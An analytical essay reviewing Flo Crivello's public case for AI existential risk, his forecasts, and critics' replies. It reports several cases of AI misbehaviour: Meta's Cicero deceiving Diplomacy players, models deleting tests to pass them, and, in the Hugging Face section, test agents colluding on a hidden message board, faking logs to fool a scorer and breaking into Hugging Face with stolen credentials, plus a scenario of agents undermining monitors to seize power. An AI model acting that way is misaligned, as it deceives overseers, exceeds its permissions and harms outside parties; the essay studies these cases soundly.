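# Flo Crivello's public case that AI existential risk is real

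## Who Flo Crivello is and where he has made his case

Flo Crivello is a French software entrepreneur in San Francisco, now an American citizen, who founded and runs Lindy. The company sells AI agents, programs that use a language model to do office work such as answering email or booking meetings. Since at least 2023 he has argued in public that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He makes this case on X, where he posts as @Altimor, and at much greater length in podcast interviews.

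Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Crivello usually calls such models "open source".

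AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In November 2023, Crivello told Nathan Labenz in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety*, that for the sake of the conversation he would define it as a seed AI, meaning one good enough at engineering or research to improve itself repeatedly. By July 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate*, he thought the word had stopped meaning anything, because the best models were already superhuman in many ways but still failed in dumb ways. He used it anyway and said that AGI had arrived.

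### From Uber to Lindy

Crivello came to AI as a software engineer. He said in *The AI Assistant Revolution with Flo Crivello of Lindy.AI*, a March 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, that he had followed the field for more than ten years, since neural networks began to do well at recognising images, and had taken online courses in it. He nearly started a sales-software company built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but concluded from his experiments that the technology was not ready.

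At Uber, Crivello led the development of Uber Works and JUMP Starter, according to Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Evolution of intelligence, Digital life, AGI*. He then founded Teamflow, which built a virtual office for remote workers. After three years of working on that problem, he thought neither Teamflow nor anyone else had solved it.

Lindy came next, launching in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Crivello had raised $50 million, and his team had been building on GPT-4 for a month before the launch. In the first version, the user typed a request into a text box, and the model worked out which applications to use and wrote the code to use them. This did not work well enough. In *Agents @ Work*, a late 2024 interview on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, he said that he and many others had overestimated how advanced language models were. His team rebuilt the product so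 that customers could put an agent "on rails". For example, a customer can now require a search of the company's help pages for every support ticket, instead of prompting the model to do one.

This history lends some credibility to his claims about what models can do, because he watches agents succeed and fail in his daily work, which many commentators on AI risk do not. But he is not an alignment researcher, and he has overestimated these systems at least once, when his own company was at stake.

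Lindy's agents run on large models built by other companies. Lindy has used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July 2026 its default was DeepSeek, one of the Chinese models Crivello wants the United States to ban. The hosts of Latent Space asked him why someone this worried would build AI products. He replied that the danger lies with whoever trains the large models, and that he could not see how a product like Lindy would get out of hand. He admitted that this was a very self-serving thing to say.

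It also fits awkwardly with how he describes the product. In June 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Feeling the AGI with Flo Crivello*, he said Lindy builds layers around a model (memory, planning, checking) that make GPT-3 roughly as capable as GPT-4, and GPT-4 roughly as capable as GPT-5. Seven months earlier he had argued that the gap between GPT-4 and AGI was engineering outside the model. If both claims are true, companies like his are working on the missing piece, and it becomes hard to separate a dangerous model layer from a harmless application layer. He could argue more narrowly that Lindy may add little to the danger, even if its layer is not free of it. An email agent held to fixed steps is a long way from a system that redesigns itself, and a competitor would sell the same thing if Lindy closed tomorrow.

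### A libertarian with one exception

Crivello calls himself a libertarian and sounds like one on most subjects. When Labenz asked him in November 2023 where he was an accelerationist, he said pretty much everywhere. At Uber he had seen cartels and regulatory capture, in which established interests bend the rules in their favor. He now saw thousands of such bodies, including private firms, unions and government agencies, all trying to get a bigger slice of the pie even if the pie shrinks. He attributed the phrase "extractive institutions" to the economist Mancur Olson, but it comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, though Olson's work on interest groups makes a similar complaint. Crivello is even harsher about Europe. He told Latent Space that he had written the continent off some fourteen years earlier, and he blamed its decline on overregulation and high taxes.

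All this puts him close to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants people to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. In the November 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he placed himself "largely in the e/acc camp". He also said he understood why the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a leading voice on that side, saw AI regulation as the same old racket.

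He then made an exception for AI. He expected AI regulation to go badly, with cartels forming, vested interests getting involved and the authorities botching ninety per cent of it, but he wanted it anyway because human extinction might be at stake. So he accepts most of what e/acc supporters say about the harms of regulation, including regulation of AI, but disagrees with them about how much there is to lose without it.

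Crivello has remained a libertarian while calling for government intervention in AI. In March 2023 he called his wish for AI regulation "very uncharacteristic of me" and compared AI with airlines, banks and new buildings, where nobody trusts private companies to police their own safety. In June 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he hated the state and thought it destroyed everything it touched, but in the same answer he asked for regulation as soon as possible. He said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, had spent ten or fifteen years looking for a way to solve alignment without asking for regulation, and had given up. In July 2026 he still called himself a libertarian while arguing that America should protect its AI companies from Chinese competition.

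A call for regulation is more striking from a libertarian than from someone who usually favors it. That is some reason to think he is sincere, though not much reason to think he is right.

Speaking up also lost Crivello the support of Andreessen, who had done a lot to build his following on Twitter and later blocked him there. Crivello told the story to Latent Space as an example of holding an unpopular view among his peers, and said that it hurt. He attributed his persistence to his upbringing. The French, he said, like to argue over dinner about whether they would have resisted the German occupation, and everyone at the table is sure they would have, though most people at the time went along. He reasoned that someone who keeps quiet when the consequences of speaking are minor will not find the courage when they are severe.

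### The posts on X

Crivello's threads on X are the least documented part of the record. Few can be read outside the platform, and the main source for the rest is what he later said about them. In late 2024 he recalled "tweet storms" about his worries and said he had come out in support of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. He dated this to a year and a half earlier, which cannot be right for the bill, since the state Senate passed it on 21 May 2024, according to *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), published on the website of Andreessen's firm. He may have been conflating general threads from 2023 with his support for the bill a year later. Other posts dealt with OpenAI's safety team and, in 2026, with Chinese models, on which he also wrote a blog post.

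In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT and before any of the interviews, Crivello posted on X that Cicero, an AI Meta had built to play the board game Diplomacy, manipulated people against their own interest. In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises aren't binding. Meta's announcement, which Arthur (2022) quoted that week, presented Cicero more favourably, as the first AI to play the game at a human level and a step towards agents that can negotiate with people and persuade them.

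Cicero had two main parts. One used the board and the conversation so far to predict what the other players would do and choose a plan. The other, a language model, wrote messages to fit the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had taken part in more than one game, and its average score was more than double the human average.

Crivello's description is trivially fair in one sense. The players compete for the same territory, so talking a rival into a move that helps you will often hurt the rival, and good human players do it all the time. The more interesting charge is that the machine deceived people. Meta's researchers wrote in *Science* that they had designed Cicero to be largely honest, and they tied its messages to the moves it was planning when it wrote them. But Cicero's plan can change after it sends a message. Bobak, in a student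 essay on Cicero, worried about deception by a system whose statements are all in some sense "truthful".

A later survey, *AI Deception* (2024), by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues, described a more blatant case. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone did so. It then told Germany that they could attack.

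Crivello was right about the deception, and earlier than most. I am less sure he was right about the manipulation, at least as an explanation of why Cicero won. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed the humans through strategy but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Cicero also learned its behavior in a game that rewards betrayal, so it is weak evidence of how an AI trained for other work would behave.

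### The interviews

Most of the detail in Crivello's case comes from interviews, and most of those are with one host, Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz counted the June 2025 episode, *Living Lindy*, as Crivello's sixth appearance on the show. The two men agree on a great deal. Like Crivello, Labenz is a technology enthusiast with libertarian instincts who has come to accept some regulation. He challenges Crivello on particulars, such as how close GPT-4 was to AGI, more than on whether the danger is real. Crivello's central claim has therefore been questioned less than the hours of interviews might suggest.

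The wording of the transcripts may also be inaccurate. The show generates them automatically and warns of errors in the words and the speakers' names. The November 2023 transcript prints some long answers twice, with small differences between the versions.

Crivello discussed risk only in the last few minutes of the March 2023 interview, recorded for Lindy's launch. He put the chance of things going very wrong with AGI at "low but non-zero". A month later, *Flo Crivello Says A.I. Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (Dowzicky, 2023), an interview for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, covered how AI would change work.

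Crivello first made his case in full in the November 2023 conversation. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, and Crivello began with the order, then discussed a switch that could shut down the world's AI chips, self-improving systems, and cooperation with China. He said he expected things to go well, but that even a 10% chance of everyone dying deserved a serious conversation.

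By the following summer he was more agitated. Chroma's *Flo Crivello on Building Lindy.AI* (2024), recorded on 20 May, is about getting agents to work in practice. A few weeks later he was back with Labenz to discuss *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI within a few years and a race with China to build it. Crivello had read it in bed and then slept five hours. He closed by saying that AGI was coming and "it is time to freak out".

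His estimate had hardly changed, however. Speaking to Latent Space in late 2024, he again put the chance of disaster at about 10%, called the figure a "vibe" and said he could not really quantify it. He thought the other 90% was something close to utopia.

The June 2025 episode was mostly about agents, but near the end he told Labenz that the world was "on track for the worst-case scenario", citing the progress of Chinese open-weight models and the readiness of OpenAI's o3 model to lie. He also acknowledged that if someone had shown him the models of 2025 back in 2019 or 2020, he would have wrongly predicted that all hell would break loose. He suspected that people were slow to exploit new technology, but said he might be missing something deeper about the world.

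That doubt did not come up again in the part of the July 2026 interview about risk. Crivello was launching a new Lindy product at the time. OpenAI models undergoing a security test had just broken out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called this the most concerning incident so far and said that friends of his at the AI companies were panicking. He told Labenz that AI was now in takeoff, meaning the stretch between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and that nobody had worked out alignment.

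## How he gets from current models to a superintelligence out of control

Crivello has never set out his whole argument in one place, so this rough summary is pieced together from his interviews. He argues that nothing in nature limits minds to the human level. An AI that is decent at engineering can start improving itself, and once AI does the research, superintelligence follows within a few years. He says companies will keep building AI because it is profitable, and that nobody knows how to make the resulting superintelligence do what people want.

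### A new form of life

In November 2023, Crivello said on The Cognitive Revolution that people were building a new form of life. Labenz, who distrusts analogies, asked how literally he meant it, and Crivello answered "pretty literally".

He based this on the history of the universe. Particles formed atoms, atoms formed molecules, and some molecules became RNA and DNA, then cells, bodies and brains. Matter keeps organising itself into more complex things, and he saw no reason for this to stop with humans. He argued that something could be as far above a person as a person is above a bacterium, and that nothing in the universe rules out a being the size of a planet or a galaxy.

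He gave a shorter version on Infinite Curiosity Pod, saying that life is whatever can grow, reproduce and evolve, and that AI "seems to check every single one of these boxes". In 2023 AI did these things only with a lot of help from engineers, who trained the models, copied them and chose which designs to keep. But viruses also need a host to copy them, and biologists still argue over whether they are alive. The label matters little, because an AI could be dangerous without being alive or conscious. When Labenz asked whether it might feel like something to be GPT-4, Crivello replied "mu", a Zen answer that rejects the question.

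The history is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out whatever didn't advance. Most ordinary matter is still thin gas, and bacteria have remained bacteria for more than three billion years. There is no general progression in which AI is the next step, but Crivello's argument needs only the claim that no known law of physics caps intelligence at the human level. Few people would deny that claim, though it has no bearing on how soon anyone will build something smarter.

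### Seed AI and the convex hull

Crivello thinks an intelligence explosion could begin before AI matches people at everything. The usual account starts at that point, because an AI that can do everything people do can also build a better AI. Crivello told Infinite Curiosity Pod that an AI needs only to be good enough at chip design, AI research or software engineering to contribute something to its own improvement, even if it is worse at the job than the average human.

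He imagined an AI that takes a day to make its next version. That version takes 20 hours to make another, the next takes perhaps 12, and eventually each round takes milliseconds. This requires the times to keep shrinking. If each round takes five-sixths as long as the one before, as in his step from 24 hours to 20, the total is 24 ÷ (1 − 5/6) = 144 hours, so an unlimited number of versions fits into six days. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the rounds get longer and progress becomes very slow. An AI that is "good enough" to help could be in either situation.

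Labenz described an experiment in which researchers, he thought at Microsoft, repeatedly ran a simple program for improving software on itself. The program came up with some advanced search methods, but then its progress levelled off. Labenz thought this was because it could not change how the underlying model was trained. Crivello saw results like this as early signs of a self-improvement loop that could reach "escape velocity".

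He thought GPT-4 was already close, and explained why using the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. He pictured everything a model has read as points in a space with many dimensions. Where the points are dense, the model does well by filling in the gaps between them. Outside that region, it does much worse than a person.

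Even so, he said, the region holds the sum of human knowledge, and a model that has read every paper in AI, mathematics and biology may already be a better researcher within it than a human. People can also enlarge the region. A model does better if the user asks it to step back and restate a problem in general terms, which Crivello took to mean that the model was translating the problem into a form it had seen before. He called such untapped ability a capabilities overhang. His best example, which he gave on The Cognitive Revolution in June 2024, was MedPrompt, a Microsoft project in which researchers got GPT-4 to beat specialised medical models by improving the prompt alone.

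The picture is geometrically imprecise. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about a hundred dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples, so models must constantly work outside it. Crivello's looser point, that models do best near what they have seen, is compatible with their argument.

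His estimate of the overhang has held up less well. Nobody managed the engineering that he thought would turn GPT-4 into AGI. He also said that if GPT-4 was not a seed AI, then "for sure GPT-5 is one". OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Zero Shot Press, *The November Revolution*), and no runaway loop followed. He may still have been right by his own definition, since a model that helps programmers at an AI company write code contributes something to its successors, but a seed AI in that sense is much less alarming than he suggested.

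### From automated research to superintelligence

In 2023 Crivello had no idea how an AI would get from self-improvement to superintelligence. By June 2024 he no longer treated the two as separate events. He said that once AI could do AI research, the field would have a thousand times as much research capacity, and very fast progress was "a foregone conclusion". He expected takeoff to last 1 to 4 years.

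He had also come to think that AGI would arrive either soon or not for a long time, a view he took from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The argument is that AI companies were about to use up several gains they could make only once. They could raise spending on a single training run to about a trillion dollars but hardly further, they would run out of data, and they would make the easy improvements to the software around the model. Crivello estimated these gains at 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in total, or a thousandfold to a millionfold. After that, the companies would have to rely mainly on better chips.

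If chips double in power every two years, they improve 32-fold in a decade, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The one-time gains would therefore equal 20 to 40 years of chip progress within six or eight years. So if AGI had not come by 2030 or 2032, Crivello expected ten more years without it.

The numbers support a slower decade, but AGI could still arrive during it. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point along the scale, a decade worth 1.5 orders of magnitude has between a quarter and a half of the chance of a period worth 3 to 6. Crivello also dismissed better model designs as "not super fast". Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would add 4.5 orders of magnitude in a decade. Progress might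 slow once companies can no longer increase their spending on experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal for his lull to happen.

A different problem with his thousandfold increase in research capacity is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would not make discoveries a thousand times as fast. By 2026 there was some early evidence on how much faster they would go.

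In May, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and other problems.

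METR also thought Anthropic's argument missed an important case, in which AI cannot yet do all of the research but already speeds it up substantially. OpenAI may have been in that position by September, when it described how it was using AI to accelerate its own research (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

The feedback Crivello described in 2023 probably now exists in at least one company, OpenAI, though the evidence is OpenAI's report on itself. But some speed-up is much less than a thousandfold one. The speed-up would probably have to keep growing to produce a takeoff of 1 to 4 years, and we can't tell from OpenAI's account whether it will.

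### How his forecasts have done

Crivello recalled in June 2024 that he had once thought AGI was 15 or 20 years away, until a friend told him over dinner that people in the field were saying five. By the time he told this story, his own estimate was also five years. He also expected AI to automate all knowledge work within 5 or 10 years.

| When he said it | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
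|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Better-than-even odds of AGI, meaning a seed AI, in 2 to 8 years | He said in July 2026 that it had arrived, but used the word differently |
| November 2023 | Superintelligence within 30 years | Open |
| June 2024 | GPT-5 in the third or fourth quarter of 2024 | Released in August 2025 |
| June 2024 | A takeoff of 1 to 4 years | He said in July 2026 that it was under way, which implies superintelligence by mid-2030 |
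| June 2024 | Another decade's wait if there is no AGI by 2030–32 | Open |

Crivello says his 2023 forecast for AGI has come true. In the July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, however, he also described large gaps in what the technology could do. An agent could write 50,000 lines of code in one go and then, "50 times a day", decide to walk to the car wash. (Chatbots have been known to advise people to walk to a nearby car wash, which would leave the car at home.) As long as the models were this "spiky", he said, people would be worth employing to fill the gaps.

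He also thought people and AI together still did better than AI alone, but he expected that to change, as it did in chess, where human advice eventually stopped helping. He said the whole field was looking for a way to let models keep learning while in use, after which things would get "crazy and scary". These views are hard to reconcile with a takeoff driven by automated research, unless takeoff includes the period when people still do much of the work. If it does, OpenAI's September account of its own research gives him some support.

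### Laundry detergent that makes gold

In June 2024 Crivello used an analogy to argue that companies wouldn't stop before AI became dangerous. He asked Labenz to imagine laundry detergent that produces gold. The more you pile up, the more gold you get and the faster it comes, but at some unknown size the pile blows up the Earth. The temptation to add more would therefore be strongest just before the explosion. Labenz had suggested that GPT-5 might be enough, since it could already serve as a doctor or a lawyer. Crivello replied that one more order of magnitude might then cure cancer, and another might solve global warming.

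He said he was comfortable with 2 or 3 more orders of magnitude but not with 6 or 10. He also expected the industry to gain 3 to 6 by the early 2030s, so by his own estimates the growth could exceed what he was comfortable with. The two ranges aren't quite comparable, though, because the second includes better software around the models.

Labenz thought a race with China was the main problem. Crivello answered that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would race without China, because automating all knowledge work would be cheap even at $10 trillion. He didn't think they needed bad intentions to do so. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it failed to deliver, and members of the team left. Crivello believed the company had meant the promise, but that a business growing so fast in such a competitive market could not regulate itself.

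Revenue growth since then has largely supported his view. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. More revenue pays for more chips. People inside the companies do see the danger. Kahn reported that on the weekend OpenAI published its account of faster research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. The detergent image leaves out that companies can get scared. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the notes to Crivello's July interview. However, a pause is easier after a visible accident, and in the image the detergent comes without warning.

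### Why a superintelligence would turn on people

Crivello says surprisingly little about this. In 2023 he was fairly optimistic about alignment, calling Anthropic's technical work "absolutely brilliant" and saying the safety side was making good progress. In 2024 he suspected that more money would not help much. By July 2026 he thought researchers were getting better at reading the inner workings of models but still didn't know what was in them. These remarks address how hard it is to control an AI but don't explain why an uncontrolled one would do harm.

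The closest he comes to giving a reason is his remark on the Infinite Curiosity Pod that it is hard to find a case in history of a less intelligent species subjugating a smarter one. Intelligence made humans dominant, he said, and we are creating something far more intelligent. This is a fair point about power, but it doesn't explain why an AI would want to dominate us. Humans evolved to compete for food and territory, whereas companies train AI systems to be useful to people.

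An argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fills the gap. He and Nate Soares make it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training rewards an AI for how it behaves, but developers can't see or choose the goals that produce the behaviour. Those goals may match what people want during training and differ from it later. Almost any goal is easier for an AI to achieve if it has more resources and no one switches it off, a point Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist correction and take what people need to live, even if it didn't hate them.

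Crivello seems to accept something like this. He told Labenz in 2024 that he found Yudkowsky's apparently outlandish claims very credible, and in 2026 that events looked "much too close" to one of Yudkowsky's essays. But he has not defended the argument in detail, and parts of it need defending. Labenz pointed out in 2024 that current models did not resemble the old thought experiment of an AI that cannot understand human values. Yudkowsky would reply that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. The harder question is whether training produces systems that pursue a goal so single-mindedly.

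### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that alarmed Crivello in July 2026 is some evidence on this. Much of what is known about it comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote after six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck with these began looking for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July one of them set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used it, posting more than 70,000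 messages and files in less than a week.

Within hours they worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they assumed the scorer would check their logs and reject a flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put one in place. Some searched Hugging Face for other runs of the test that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it found a way in by uploading a malicious dataset, and another agent got its own code running on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

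The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly to help the others. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts METR studied, an agent had faked part of its record so that it appeared to run one command while running another. These were small tests, and in the cases METR saw, the faking was aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, though people would have read the same logs.

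Crivello spoke a month before METR published any of this and did not say why he found the incident more concerning than any earlier one. The notes to his interview describe an attempt to steal the answer key. METR's finding is more unsettling because the agents could already produce the answers and were trying to deceive whoever checked them.

Nobody gave the agents the goal of breaking into companies. They were trying to get a passing score, and to get it they stole access, deceived a supervisor and recruited help. This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because he and Omohundro predicted that harmful behaviour would grow out of mundane goals. However, the agents did not improve themselves or fight to stay running, and some ended their own runs early to benefit the others. People also regained control, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

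METR did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done anything worse. It also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. It said in a statement quoted by Defense One (2026) that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in the setup it uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about the models companies run internally before release, and a takeoff would begin with those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge.

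Crivello never describes how that could end in a takeover, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, does in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She imagines agents hiding inside an AI company and weakening the systems meant to catch them. They recruit each new, more capable model until they control the company's AI development. By then governments and armies may depend on the company's systems, and the agents can seize power. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to this scenario, and thought agents would probably be able to manage the first step within another six months. The halfway figure is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring this. Her scenario also requires agents to stay hidden for a long time, and the agents in the attack barely tried to hide.

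## How he answers people who call the risk science fiction

Plenty of people reject Crivello's case just because AI agents that hide inside the company that built them and later seize power sound like the plot of a film. He replies to them at various points in his interviews, most fully in his June 2024 conversation with The Cognitive Revolution.

### The shark tornado

Crivello asked Labenz to imagine hearing strong evidence that someone will come to his house tomorrow and kill his family, and also being told that a shark tornado is coming. Most people, he said, would hear "shark tornado" and dismiss both warnings, although the evidence about the killer hadn't changed.

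He thought the public debate about AI had gone wrong in the same way. People hear Yudkowsky predict that a superintelligence will spread through the universe, and they stop listening before they reach claims that don't depend on that prediction. So Crivello separated three claims, all of which he believes: AI will automate all knowledge work, people will use it to do terrible things, and an AI may go rogue. He said he understood why people doubt that an AI would go rogue, but he could not understand how anyone doubts that people will misuse it.

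This is a fair complaint about how people argue. But if the claims are separate, each needs its own evidence. If AI replaced every office worker or helped a criminal rob a bank, that would be little evidence about whether an AI would turn on people, and most of Crivello's case for extinction rests on a rogue AI. A listener can therefore agree with him about jobs and crime without becoming more worried about extinction.

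Crivello presented his claim about jobs as uncontroversial. "No practitioner disputes that," he said. He was probably describing the people he talks to in San Francisco, because many practitioners did dispute it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, had come out five months earlier. The respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, well beyond the 5 or 10 years that Crivello allowed for knowledge work.

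Grba (2025) makes a more careful version of the science-fiction complaint in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writing that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, partly because its core concepts are vague and partly because there is something to gain from the excitement. That is a good reason to discount a forecast from an AI company or from Crivello. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a specific mechanism by which AI could cause catastrophe, which has to be examined on its merits.

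Crivello offered one such mechanism in June 2025, again on The Cognitive Revolution. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding results, and people worried about AI had long predicted that it would teach models to cheat. Early chatbots rarely cheated, which he attributed to their makers training them mostly by example. Then the companies scaled up reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning and code. Crivello said that when he asked a model to fix a broken component, it removed the component. Other models deleted the test their code was supposed to pass. He thought this should move people "a couple of points" towards the pessimists. That seems about right, because deleting a test is only a nuisance, but the pessimists had predicted this kind of behaviour for the reason it occurred.

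### Proof and the 10% threshold

Another common objection is that nobody has proved the risk is real. The blogger daveshap wrote in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* that the rest of the world heard the pessimists' thought experiments, shrugged and moved on.

Crivello thinks people who call the risk science fiction put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In June 2024 Labenz asked him for a coherent story in which AGI or superintelligence fails to arrive. Crivello suggested that the companies might run out of data, then said it was the wrong question. He argued that governments prepare for nuclear war and pandemics without proof that either will happen, and that if there is some chance of something very bad, it is worth spending "a few billion bucks" on it.

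Crivello expected things to go well, but his argument holds even if disaster is unlikely, as long as the chance is large enough to act on.

With 8 billion people alive, his 10% chance of everyone dying amounts to 800 million expected deaths. The 10% is only a guess, and other estimates are lower. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38%. Even 0.38% comes to about 30 million expected deaths. A few billion dollars looks cheap at any of these numbers, provided the money does some good.

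*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts consistently overestimate the dangers of their own field. The tournament also lends this some support, since the experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters'. The post adds that forecasts more than ten years out are almost useless for policy, and that the base rate for human extinction is zero. That base rate isn't much comfort, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. And if forecasts that far out are useless, nobody can be confident that the risk is small either.

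The calculation gets much harder when the measure costs more than a few billion dollars. Slowing AI down would also delay whatever good it does, and Crivello expects a great deal of good. In an exchange on Haggstrom's blog, one participant would accept a 1% risk of extinction for the potential gain, and would seriously consider 20%. Someone replied that ordinary people should at least be asked for permission first. That reply fits Crivello's position better than the calculation does, because in 2023 he asked for a conversation.

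### Hitting a wall

In June 2024 many people thought progress had stalled, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about 18 months earlier and nothing clearly better had come out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, had written an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* as early as 2022. Crivello replied that people had been saying this for 10 or 20 years.

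His evidence was mostly about cost. Models about as good as GPT-4 had become roughly 100 times cheaper and 10 to 100 times faster. The amount of text they could read at once had also grown from 4,000 tokens (often words or parts of words) to a million. Labenz had given one of them, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, his last 250 emails and asked for a character sketch of their author. It took about 45 seconds and cost less than 20 cents.

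None of this ruled out a stall in AI capabilities. A car industry can keep making cheaper cars after it stops making faster ones. Crivello argued that whatever makes a model cheaper to run usually makes it cheaper to train as well, so the same budget would soon buy a better one. He admitted in the same conversation that he found the reasoning of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, "very underwhelming".

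He turned out to be right, though GPT-5 came later than he expected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI's November 2025 estimate was a doubling every 8 months, or less than threefold a year. Newer models have since beaten even the faster trend. AI may do better at hacking than at other work, since a model can check whether a break-in has worked, but it's hard to see how a field that stalled in 2024 could produce these numbers.

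### What the experts think

Crivello complains that when some of the most famous AI experts became worried, people like Andreessen stopped mentioning experts instead of changing their minds. He told The Cognitive Revolution about an interview with Andreessen, which he thought dated from between 2017 and 2020. As he recalled it, Andreessen said that he didn't know anything about AI, but that the experts did and they weren't worried. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work laid much of the foundation for modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Crivello's point is a good one if he remembers the interview correctly.

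By June 2024 he had gone much further, saying that there was now a consensus and that every one of the "top 3 or 5" most-cited researchers was sounding the alarm. This was true of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for their work on deep learning, had told the BBC a year earlier that the fear of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". Whether LeCun ranks in the top five depends on whose citation count is used, and the views of a few famous researchers are a poor measure of consensus.

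The survey by Grace and colleagues is a better one. The researchers it surveyed answered in late 2023, about when Crivello was speaking. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. About two thirds thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Crivello's estimate was therefore ordinary among researchers, though not a consensus, which is a strong answer to anybody who calls the risk a tinfoil-hat theory.

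He also said that people should treat "AI risk deniers" like climate change deniers, who are "politely ignored". This comparison doesn't work. Climate scientists have measured the planet's warming and agree almost unanimously that human emissions are the main cause, whereas the extinction argument is a forecast about machines nobody has built. It is more like the debate over how bad climate change could get in the worst case, where serious scientists disagree and nobody calls the less worried ones deniers.

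Two years later, in July 2026, Crivello complained to The Cognitive Revolution that prominent people, including well-known venture capitalists, had insulted him too, over a blog post about Chinese models. He asked them to address the argument and stop attacking each other's intentions, which was better advice than he had given in 2024.

### Regulatory capture

Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction because they want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Crivello answered in November 2023 that OpenAI's founders had worried about extinction from the start. If the worry was a trick, he argued, it was "one hell of a plan" to set up a company and create an industry just to capture its regulators later.

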